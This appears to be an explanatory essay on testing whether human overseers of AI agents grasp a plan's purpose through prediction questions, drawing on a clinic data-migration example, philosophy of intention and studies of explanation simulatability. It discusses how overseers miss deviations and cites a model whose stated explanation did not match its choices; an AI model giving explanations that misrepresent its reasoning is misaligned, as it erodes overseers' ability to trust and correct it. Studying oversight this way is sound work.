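# Testing whether an overseer understands a plan's purpose by asking for predictions

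## What it means to understand a plan's purpose, and how a question can test it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little human help. Agents can do damage quickly, so the people who use them often have an agent write out its plan for a person, the overseer, to approve before it starts. The overseer usually also has to notice if the plan goes wrong once the agent is working. An overseer can follow every step of a plan without knowing what the steps are for, and then has little basis for interpreting anything unexpected in the agent's log.

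One proposed check is to ask the overseer for predictions, such as what should happen next or what should happen if the backup fails. Such a question, called a prediction probe, describes a situation and asks what will or should happen in it, and the tester fixes the right answer in advance. The idea comes from research on explaining AI models, where investigators test whether people can predict a model's output. Researchers have also put related questions to airline pilots and army officers. For safety, it matters whether the people who answer well also notice when the execution goes wrong.

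### A plan for moving a clinic's records

A small medical clinic wants to move its appointment records to a new computer system. An AI agent proposes to do it like this:

1. Freeze edits in the old system.
2. Make a backup.
3. Transfer the records to the new system.
4. Compare the record counts in the two systems, and compare 200 sampled records in full.
5. Switch the staff over to the new system.
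6. Delete the old copy after 30 days.

The purpose is that no appointment goes missing and the clinic stays open.

Reciting this list would prove little about whether someone understands the plan's purpose, because the same six steps can serve a different one. Suppose a dental practice adopts the same plan because the lease on its old server is ending and patient data must not stay on the machine. The dentists' main goal is to delete the data, and moving the appointments is just a necessary step. If the deletion fails on day 30, the dentists need another way to wipe the server, whereas the clinic could keep its old copy for another month without losing anything it cared about.

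A well-known pair of cases in philosophy, which Michael Bratman discusses in a passage in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, shows the difference between a plan's effects and its purpose. Strategic Bomber attacks a factory knowing that the raid will kill children, while Terror Bomber attacks a school in order to kill them. Both raids kill the children and weaken the enemy by the same amount, so comparing the damage would not distinguish the two pilots. News that the children had left the area would distinguish them, because Terror Bomber would no longer have a reason for the mission and Strategic Bomber would continue as before.

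### What a step is for

"Purpose" here means both the outcome that the whole plan is for and the condition that each step secures on the way to that outcome. AI planning, the branch of computer science in which programs work out sequences of actions, represents the second precisely with causal links. A causal link connects a step A that secures a condition p to a step B that needs p. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) uses causal links to record the role that each step plays in achieving the goal. Step A is the link's producer and step B its consumer, and chains of links run through the plan to the goal. The paper defines a threat to a link as any step that might fall between producer and consumer and undo the condition.

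In the clinic plan, the transfer needs the records to stay unchanged while it runs, and the freeze secures that condition. A maintenance job that lifted the freeze at midnight, with the transfer still running, would be a threat. A receptionist could then move Mrs Okafor's appointment in the old system after the agent had copied it, and the new system would show the wrong day.

A program can also recover the links from a finished plan. The method in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) works backwards from the goals, keeping a list of conditions that the goals or later steps still need. At each step, it checks whether the step's effects supply any of these conditions. If so, it records a link, removes the condition from the list, and adds the conditions that the step itself needs.

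The clinic's goal requires the staff to be working in a system that holds every appointment. The switch moves them to the new system. Before the switch, the transfer must put the records in that system, and the comparison must show someone that they are all there. The records must not change during the transfer, so the plan includes a freeze. The clinic must also stay open. It is already open at the start, so no step has to secure that, but a step could disrupt it, as a freeze lasting a day would.

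Two steps have no link. Deleting the old copy does nothing for the appointments or the opening hours, so it must serve some further wish, perhaps that patient data should not sit on a machine nobody maintains. The 30-day wait does serve the appointments, because it allows a month for missing ones to be noticed. The other unlinked step is the backup. No later step needs it, because the calculation covers only the case where every step works. A backup is used in a restore, and the plan contains no restore because everybody hopes to avoid one. To see what the backup is for, one has to suppose that something has gone wrong.

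### Why failure shows purpose

An onlooker can't see the purpose of the other steps either, as long as the steps work. Watching the freeze take effect, the backup finish and the transfer start shows only the order of events. Philosophers who study intention have met the same difficulty with people, and two of their tests also work well for plans. Using these tests doesn't require deciding whether an AI agent has intentions, because the purpose in question is the clinic's.

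In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, R. A. Duff separates the results a person acts to bring about from those the person merely expects. Duff's "test of failure" asks whether the person would count the action as a failure if the result did not come about. Duff's example is a teacher who gives Pat's essay the fail grade it deserves, knowing that the grade will hurt Pat and rather liking the idea. Suppose Pat is not hurt. If the teacher still thinks the grading went fine, hurting Pat was a side effect, even if a welcome one. If the teacher feels that the action failed, hurting Pat was part of the aim. So a person can expect a result, and even want it, without acting for its sake. In the book's next chapter, *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, Duff requires only that the action fail at least in part. A transfer that loses three appointments out of 40,000 has mostly worked, but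 the clinic would still count the three as a failure.

Bratman tests whether a person intends something by what they go on to think about. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes a runner who intends to reach the track by 9 a.m. and run a marathon, and who knows that the race will wear down a pair of sneakers. The runner is disposed to work out how to get to the track, but not how to wear down the sneakers. If the car won't start, the runner looks up the buses, but if the sneakers come through the race as good as new, the runner doesn't look for another way to wear them down.

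The freeze also has a foreseen side effect, which is that receptionists can't enter bookings for an hour or so. If they take bookings on paper and type them in later, the freeze hasn't failed by Duff's test, because the old records didn't change. By Bratman's test, nobody has any reason to look for a way to stop the paper bookings. But if a patient changes an appointment through the clinic's website, which the freeze didn't cover, the records have changed. The freeze has then failed, and the agent should look for another way to keep the records from changing. An overseer who thinks the freeze is meant to stop people booking will get both cases wrong, worrying about the paper bookings and ignoring the change made through the website.

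Duff argues that the test of failure, when applied to means, has to use what the person believed when acting. In his example, a swindler writes to Pat posing as a poor widow, and Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The swindler intended to deceive Pat, having believed that no money would come otherwise. Applying the test to the actual outcome might seem to show no such intention, because the money came without the deception. The same rule applies to scoring answers about a plan. If the agent skips the comparison and the transfer turns out to have been perfect, no harm follows, but the comparison still had a purpose because nobody knew at the time that the copy was complete. An answer key based on the outcome would wrongly reward overseers for saying that the comparison had no purpose.

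Purposes also tend to have more than one part. Duff imagines a gunman who shoots from 200 yards although a closer shot would be surer. The gunman wants both to kill the victim and to escape, and neither desire alone explains the distance. The clinic's purpose also has two parts, which is why it won't shut for two days even though that would make the transfer safer. An overseer who has understood only the part about protecting appointments will answer that, if the transfer stalls, the freeze should stay on until the repair is finished. That would protect every record, but nobody could book in the patients who are waiting.

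Philosophers dispute some of this. Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, describes Ben, whom a billionaire pays to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers a family inside and carries on. By Bratman's criteria, Ben does not intend the deaths, because he has no need to work out how to bring them about and makes no effort to ensure them. But Ben thought about the deaths and chose to go ahead, and someone who knowingly chooses a whole package plausibly intends what is in it. Peet proposes that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. The dispute matters less for testing an overseer, because both accounts depend on the same prediction, that Ben would spare the family if he could do so and keep pumping. A prediction probe can ask the overseer for that prediction without using the word "intend".

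A harder limit arises when two results are nearly the same event. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, discusses two trapped safe-crackers who dismember a man blocking their air supply. Strictly, their plan doesn't require his death, but it would be odd to say that they intended only the dismemberment. Delaney thinks some effects are too close to divide cleanly into intended and foreseen, and knows of nobody who has said precisely how close is too close. In the clinic plan, deleting the old copy and losing the option of going back to it are also nearly the same event. If a tester asked which of them the step was for, the right answer would be open to dispute, so the question wouldn't measure the overseer's understanding.

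### Forward, counterfactual and step-failure questions

Duff's fuller account of acting for a purpose consists of two conditionals. The person would not have acted unless they wanted the result and believed the action might produce it, and they would have done something else if they had seen a much more efficient way to get the same result. Both conditionals are about situations that did not occur. This is the best argument for using predictions to test understanding of purpose, because a question about an altered situation is about the kind of fact that purpose consists in, while a question about the order of the steps can be answered from memory.

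Some prediction probes leave the situation unchanged. Forward simulation means predicting what a system will output, or what a plan does next, from a given situation. For example, a question might be, *"The transfer has finished without errors. What does the agent do next?"* Anyone with the list can answer that the agent compares the counts and the 200 sampled records. Forward questions get harder when the list doesn't settle the answer, for instance when the transfer finishes with a warning that the plan never mentions.

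Counterfactual simulation means predicting what would change if one element of a known case were different. *Suppose the agent did the work on a Sunday night, when nobody, including patients, could log in to the old system. Which step could it leave out?* It could leave out the freeze, because the records wouldn't change anyway. The overseer can't get this answer from the list. They have to know which condition the freeze supplies and see that it already holds.

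A step-failure question is a counterfactual question that supposes a named step has failed and asks what should happen next. *The backup stops halfway because the disk is full. What should happen now?* The agent should not start the transfer. It should free some space or write the backup somewhere else, and if that will take hours, it should lift the freeze so the clinic can work in the meantime. Someone who thinks the backup is a routine archive copy will say the agent can carry on and make the backup later.

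The right answer also depends on whether a question asks what *will* happen or what *should*. Suppose the comparison finds 12 of 40,000 records missing, and the agent is set to continue whenever the shortfall is below 0.1 percent. The system will switch the staff over, but to serve the plan's purpose it should hold the switch and find the 12 records. An overseer who can give both answers has found a fault before it does any harm.

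People can also be good at one kind of question and bad at the other. An engineer who knows the agent's settings by heart might get every will-question right without knowing why a clinic cares about 12 records, while the clinic's head receptionist might get the should-questions right and the will-questions wrong. A tester who adds the two scores together can't tell these people apart. The tester can answer a will-question by running the agent on a dummy copy and watching what it does. But someone who knows the clinic has to decide the answer to a should-question, and sensible people may disagree, for example over how many hours of frozen bookings a clean backup is worth.

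### Deviations and harmless changes

A deviation is anything in the execution that defeats or endangers the plan's purpose, even if the agent follows every listed step. A harmless change departs from the steps but leaves the purpose intact.

| What the agent does | Does it match the list? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the backup to a different disk because the usual one is full | No | Harmless change |
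| Compares all 40,000 records instead of 200 | No | Harmless change |
| Deletes the old copy on day 3 | No | Deviation |
| Compares the old database with itself | Yes, on paper | Deviation |
| Draws all 200 sampled records from last year's appointments | Yes | Deviation |

The self-comparison is the worst of these. Because of a mistake in a file path, the agent reads the old database twice and compares it with itself. The counts agree, and all 200 of the records it checks match. The log shows a clean pass, probably cleaner than a real comparison would have produced, and the step is complete. But the result provides no information about the new system, which was the step's only purpose. The switch goes ahead because of this result, and 30 days later the agent deletes the old database, the only copy that was certain to be correct.

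Whether a change to a plan is harmless depends on the details. Using a different disk is harmless if the disk is sound and nothing else will overwrite it, but it is a deviation if the transfer is about to fill that disk. An overseer therefore can't learn a list of permitted changes in advance and has to ask each time whether the condition the step was meant to secure still holds.

Scoring an overseer therefore requires counting both hits, which are deviations the overseer flags, and false alarms, which are harmless changes the overseer flags. Hits alone are not a useful measure, since someone who stops every run will catch every deviation. Suppose the clinic plan is run 20 times, ten with a deviation and ten with a harmless change. One overseer flags nine of the deviations and eight of the harmless changes. Another flags seven deviations and one harmless change. The first catches more deviations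 but seems to object to nearly anything unusual, while the second is much better at telling deviations from harmless changes. That ability is called detection sensitivity, and there is a standard formula for it. False alarms also do harm in the clinic, where each needless halt can keep the bookings frozen.

Someone who only checks the run against the list would wrongly stop the backup to the second disk and the comparison of all 40,000 records, and would wrongly allow the self-comparison.

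### From a right answer to a caught error

The case for testing overseers with predictions depends on three plausible claims, any of which can fail. Understanding a plan's purpose leads to right answers, right answers indicate that the overseer knows what to watch for, and watching for the right things leads to detecting problems.

People can answer correctly without understanding the plan. "Stop and tell someone" is a decent reply to almost any question about a failed step in almost any plan, so a cautious person who has not read the clinic plan could score quite well. A tester can guard against this by asking which condition is now missing and what would restore it. General ability is harder to guard against. Careful, experienced people may both answer the questions well and catch more errors, which would make the two scores rise together even if understanding this particular plan contributed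 nothing.

It is less certain that an overseer who answers well will also notice a failure during a run. A step-failure question states the failure, as in *The comparison has found missing records. What should happen?* Any overseer who understands the plan will say that the switch must wait. In the run with the self-comparison, the overseer sees a pass and has to wonder, unprompted, whether the comparison read the right two databases. A program can do part of this work. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* uses causal links computed from the plan to list the facts to monitor during execution, so nobody has to think of them. But such a list for the clinic would leave out the backup, which had no link, and an entry saying "copy confirmed complete" is only as reliable as the check that fills it in.

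An overseer can also watch a run and miss a problem for more mundane reasons. The log may show "comparison passed" without the names of the databases, so even an overseer who knows exactly what to look for can't find it there. Or the names may appear on line 900, which the overseer reaches late in the afternoon, after approving thirty other runs in which that line was fine.

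## Tests of whether people can predict an AI model from its explanations

Asking people for predictions began as a way to grade explanations. Nobody can follow the inner calculations of most modern AI models, so researchers have built programs that explain a model's outputs, for instance by highlighting the words in a text that influenced it most. If people predict the model better after reading such explanations, they have learned something about it. A test for overseers grades the person rather than the explanation, but it uses the same kinds of question and has many of the same problems.

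### The 2017 proposal

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that researchers mostly judged explanations by whether they looked reasonable. They thought the best test was to use the explanations in the real job, for example by giving them to doctors and seeing whether the doctors diagnose better. Such experiments are expensive and need experts, so they also proposed simpler tasks that kept the essence of the job and that lay people could do. In one, forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and works out how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

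Simulation was therefore a substitute for the real task from the beginning, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem what a simplified task has to preserve. An overseer's real task is noticing when execution goes wrong, so the open problem for overseers is predictive validity, meaning how well test scores forecast performance on that task. Predictive validity can't be assumed, because later experiments with apartment prices and with nutrition found that people who predict a model well do not always catch its errors.

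### Predicting before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the proposal into a controlled experiment. They measured simulatability, the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's behaviour, usually after seeing an explanation. They first had to deal with a flaw in the original design. Many explanations contain the model's output, so a person can predict it without understanding the model. LIME, for example, approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and its explanations include the predicted output.

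The experiment used two classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed classes. One labeled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations. The student then put the examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. Next, the student studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, then predicted the same new cases again, without seeing explanations for them. The difference in accuracy between the two rounds was the estimated effect of the explanations.

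The counterfactual test also had two rounds. In both, the student saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. In the second round, the student also saw an explanation of the model's output for the original input only, so that the explanation couldn't reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal supplied the alteration themselves because asking people to invent one, as in the 2017 proposal, is harder on a large scale. Later researchers mostly did the same.

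A student could also do well by ignoring the model and judging the review, since a good classifier will usually label an obviously positive review correctly. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases on which the model was wrong as often as it was right, so that a student who always gave the true label would score 50 percent. They also balanced the altered inputs so that half kept their original output.

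They collected 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, the students predicted correctly about 63 percent of the time on the reviews and 71 percent on the income data. The table gives the change in accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points. The first two columns of numbers combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method and what it shows | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
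|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the most influential features | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor: a rule that is enough for the output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype: the most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary: small edits that flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite: all four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant, LIME's on the income data and Prototype's in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons at the usual threshold, we would expect about one significant result by chance. The margins of error were also wide, roughly nine points either way for both significant results. No group studied the examples a second time without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain, although most gains are so small that practice probably had little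 effect.

In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the Anchor explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. The students then had to predict the output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The model rated this one negative, and only 7 of 13 responses, across all the methods, were right. Anchor's rule applies only to sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the second sentence. An overseer of the clinic plan can have the same gap, knowing that the transfer starts once the backup finishes but not what should happen if the backup never finishes.

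Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. The ratings didn't predict who would be right in the counterfactual test. For the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest link is still possible, as they acknowledged, but the result is a reason not to test overseers by asking whether the plan makes sense to them.

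### Steering a model without being able to predict it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) returned to a test closer to the 2017 version, in which people look for the change themselves. Its 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People do this with around 60 percent accuracy, compared with almost 90 percent for the models, so the participants had few useful hunches of their own. They guessed how the model would classify a review, then edited the review to move the model toward the opposite answer without changing what the review said about the stay. During training, they could see the model's confidence change as they typed.

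No explanation reliably improved people's guesses of the model's verdict, but some helped people edit reviews to change it. One group trained with highlighted text and a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each verdict. In a later test without these explanations, the group flipped the verdict on 32 percent of the reviews, compared with 12 percent for people who had never had explanations. The group's guesses were correct 56 percent of the time, about the same as the 57 percent for people who had never had explanations.

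These people had learned which words changed the model's output, but not how all the words in a review combined to produce it. Predicting the model's output and knowing what would change it are therefore separate abilities, and a tester who wants to measure both has to ask about both.

### Precision, generality and "cannot tell"

Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, set out formally what it would mean for such an explanation to support predictions. Someone who reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation forms a mental model. They treat this as a function *h* that takes any new question and returns either the answer the person expects from the model or "cannot tell". Let *C* be the set of new questions for which the person can tell. Then:

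- simulation precision = the share of questions in *C* on which *h* gives the model's actual answer
- simulation generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader then gets five new questions.

| New question | Reader expects | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes |
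| Can pelicans fly? | yes | yes |
| Can ostriches fly? | yes | yes |
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no |
| Can bats fly? | cannot tell | yes |

The question about bats doesn't count, because the explanation is only about birds. Three of the other four predictions match the model's answers, so precision is 0.75. The ostrich prediction counts as a match even though the model is wrong about ostriches, since the reader was predicting the model's answer. For generality, one of the similarity measures that Chen and colleagues used divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words like "can". "Sparrows fly" and "pelicans fly" share one word out of three. Every pair here has a similarity of one third, so generality is 0.67. If the reader could also predict the model's answer to whether a robin could cross a river without a bridge, a question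 that shares no words with the others, generality would rise to 0.80.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, and found an average precision of about 80 percent. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find.

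How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision. The correlation was about 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, while agreement among the people who judged convincingness was about 0.38. This result agrees with Hase and Bansal's and is stronger evidence.

A test for overseers should include "cannot tell" as an answer. For example, the clinic plan doesn't specify what the agent will do if the transfer finishes with a warning. An overseer who says so has read the plan better than one who confidently predicts that the agent will carry on, even if the agent does carry on. This is difficult because people disagree about what they can predict from an explanation. After reading that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because its average lifespan is shorter, some of the annotators thought they could tell what the model would say about turtles and sharks,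 while others thought they couldn't.

### Explanations help machines more than people

A precision of 80 percent doesn't reveal how often readers would have been right with no explanation at all. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built that comparison into their measure. They gave 18 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and its explanation. Then a second model, the predictor, forecast the first one's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar case also came from the real data and differed in at most two features. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

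gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the explanations have eliminated 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, and all 18 models had a positive gain.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the sexes were swapped, so that going straight would kill the women, it swerved and killed the men.

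Every predictor in that study was an LLM. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. Each person saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, and then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation available. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale.

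This is the most worrying result of the group for anyone approving plans. The explanations made people barely better at predicting the model but much more confident that they could. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a detail that sounded relevant. One decided that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The study used only 50 starting questions, so the true gain in accuracy could easily be zero or five points instead of the measured two. The error would have to be much larger for the gain in accuracy to match the rise in confidence.

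On the same kind of task, strong LLM judges improved by about 15 points and weak ones by about 30. On the items that people had also done, the judge and the people made the same yes/no prediction only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. A tester who tries out questions on an LLM will therefore learn rather little about how overseers will do.

Accuracy also depended on the type of follow-up question. Some of Hong and Roth's questions changed an assumption in the original, such as supposing that France had a president instead of a king and asking whether the president would visit Berlin. This type is the closest of theirs to a step-failure question, which also removes something the original case relied on. People did worst on it, with 36 percent right before the explanation and 40 percent after, both worse than guessing. Their comments suggest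 that they couldn't tell how the model would respond to the new conditions because the explanation dealt with the original ones.

### Right answers that bypass the explanation

An explanation may improve predictions without teaching anyone about the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and most of the gain remained. The gain fell most for the GPT-5 family, from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. They reasonably take the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but the remaining 31.7 percent didn't require such knowledge.

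Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found much the same with a different task. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Three small open models answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to the second question in each pair. There were two kinds of explanation: feature attributions, which named the parts of the passage that had most influenced the answer, and self-generated rationales, which were the model's own account. The figures are gains in the percentage of exactly correct predictions, from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

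| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attributed evidence, rewritten fluently by an LLM | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The step-by-step reasoning did best by a wide margin, but most of the benefit remained when the predictor used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. This can happen when the reasoning includes an observation about the passage that would help predict any competent reader's answer. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning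 included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Given that observation, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave LLM predictors a description of the classification task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. On several datasets the predictors still matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time. The classifier was wrong on half of the cases, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so a predictor that always gave the true label would have matched it 50 percent of the time. Predictors that reached 70 percent must also have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because some texts mislead both. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions only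 a little.

Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0", didn't solve the problem. The predictors then needed to find out which class was which, and the best-scoring "explanation" stated that Class_0 meant surgeon and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues used fairly small predictors with their reasoning switched off. Larger ones might make more use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task unaided. The researchers' advice includes using more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong and choosing tasks that can't be solved from general knowledge.

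People, like LLMs, can therefore give a right answer from background knowledge. Someone with ten years in IT can say that a transfer should wait for its backup without having read the clinic's plan. That answer shows that the person knows what backups are for, but it isn't evidence that they understood this plan. A tester can put the same questions to similar people who haven't read the plan and see how much better the overseers do.

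It also helps to ask questions that people can't answer from general knowledge alone, such as the one about the failed deletion on day 30. The right answer differs between the clinic and the dentists, so an expert who has seen only the six steps would have to guess.

### When the thing to predict is a plan

A classifier sorts thousands of inputs into the same few classes, so Hase and Bansal could ask each student about as many as 32 inputs and average the results. A plan may run only once. With one question for each of the clinic plan's six steps, a single lucky guess would raise an overseer's score by 17 percentage points. A classifier also has recorded mistakes to ask about, while for a plan the tester has to invent the failures. The tester can invent more of them, but several questions about the backup would mostly test the same understanding.

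Answers about a plan are also harder to mark than answers in most of these experiments, which offered two possible outputs. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that hardly anyone could predict a model's exact summary from an explanation, though the explanation can still narrow the range, for example to summaries that mention the opening ceremony. An answer key for a plan can likewise define a range of acceptable answers. For a question about a failed backup, the tester can accept any answer that keeps the transfer from starting until a complete backup exists.

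Chen and colleagues suggest another workaround, which is to mix the model's real output with fakes and ask people to pick out the real one. That would make answers easy to mark, but it would also make the question easier for an overseer, because a list of options that includes "hold the transfer" supplies the idea that the transfer might need to wait.

The biggest difference is how answers are judged. In the simulation tests, the right answer is whatever the model did, including its mistakes, and Hase and Bansal took steps to keep knowledge of the truth from helping people predict it. That standard suits will-questions, but the right answer to a should-question depends on the plan's purpose. There, the tester is looking for knowledge of what should happen.

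## The apartment-price experiments: better prediction, worse error correction

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to guess what price a model would give an apartment, then estimate what the apartment had actually sold for. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and pre-registered each one, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. People who could see a simple model's formula were the best at predicting its prices. But people who could see a formula, simple or not, were worse at correcting a price that was far too high.

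### Four ways of presenting the same prices

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York, and everyone saw the same eight features of each one, such as the number of bathrooms, the square footage and the distance from the subway. The models were linear regressions, which multiply each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and add up the results. The simpler of the two used only two features:

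price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model used all eight features. Half of the people with a model saw its coefficients (a "clear" model). The rest knew how many features their model used but not how it combined them (a "black box"). This two-by-two design produced four groups of about 250 people, and a fifth group had no model.

The two models were about equally accurate. With one exception, the researchers tested people on apartments that both models priced the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000. The four groups therefore saw the same apartments and the same prices, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

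Each person practised on ten apartments, seeing the true price after each, and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The researchers calculated two quantities:

- simulation error = the difference between the model's price and the person's guess of the model's price
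- deviation = the difference between the model's price and the person's own estimate of the selling price

The first ten test apartments were ordinary, and people did well to stay close to the model's price because its average error was about $180,000, compared with $331,000 for people who had no model. The last two had odd layouts that made the model's price far too high, so a large deviation from it meant the person had corrected a mistake. The table gives the averages for the ordinary apartments.

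| Presentation | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people with the clear two-feature model predicted its output best, by a margin far too large to be due to chance (t(994) = −12.06, where values beyond about ±2 are significant). Seeing the coefficients helped when there were two of them, but people who saw eight did worse than those who saw none.

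The researchers had also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box. They found no significant difference (p = 0.5), and everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's price.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment, number 12, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers invented it to exploit the $350,000 that both models add for each bathroom. The two-feature formula gives a price of $1,516,000, but with a single bathroom it would give $816,000. Apartment 12 has no true price because it was invented, but apartment 11, a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, had sold for $649,000.

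People with a clear model stayed closer to the $1.5 million than people with a black box (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The researchers suspected that seeing the formula would help, but they didn't specify a direction when they registered the hypothesis. The effect was small. Their statistical tables imply an average difference of about $37,000, roughly a fifth of the standard deviation between people.

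For apartment 11, which the models priced at $1.1 or $1.2 million, the four groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates deviated from the model's price (F(3,994) = 1.03, p = 0.379). The apartment had a true price, so the researchers could also measure accuracy, and people with clear models were less accurate (F(1,994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). Moving down from the model's price toward the true price increases deviation and reduces error, but the two results can both hold if some estimates were above the model's price or below the true one. Deviation is therefore an imperfect measure of correction. The version of the paper published in 2021 also cautions that someone can correct a price without understanding why the model got it wrong.

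On the ordinary apartments in this experiment, people with clear models departed from the model slightly more than the black-box groups did (p = 0.016), which suggests that they didn't simply trust it more. They departed from it less when its prediction was absurd. This resembles an overseer who stops harmless changes to a plan but lets through deviations from its purpose. The result for ordinary apartments is shaky, because the difference fell short of significance in the second experiment and reversed in the third.

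The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case Manhattan prices had confused anyone. The clear two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate (t(594) = −10.41). People with clear models again corrected the model's error on apartment 12 less, and the gap was more pronounced (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). This time the researchers had registered the direction of this effect in advance. For apartment 11, how far people deviated from the model's prediction again did not differ significantly between clear and black-box models (p = 0.069).

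### Estimating first, and a warning about odd layouts

In the third experiment, 1,000 new people estimated all twelve prices before hearing about a model. They then saw each apartment again, with the model's price next to their own estimate, and gave a final answer. The clear models no longer had a significant disadvantage on apartment 11 (p = 0.337) or apartment 12 (p = 0.847).

Estimating first may have made people look properly at each layout. But the researchers had also dropped the step of guessing the model's price and cut the practice from ten apartments to three, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

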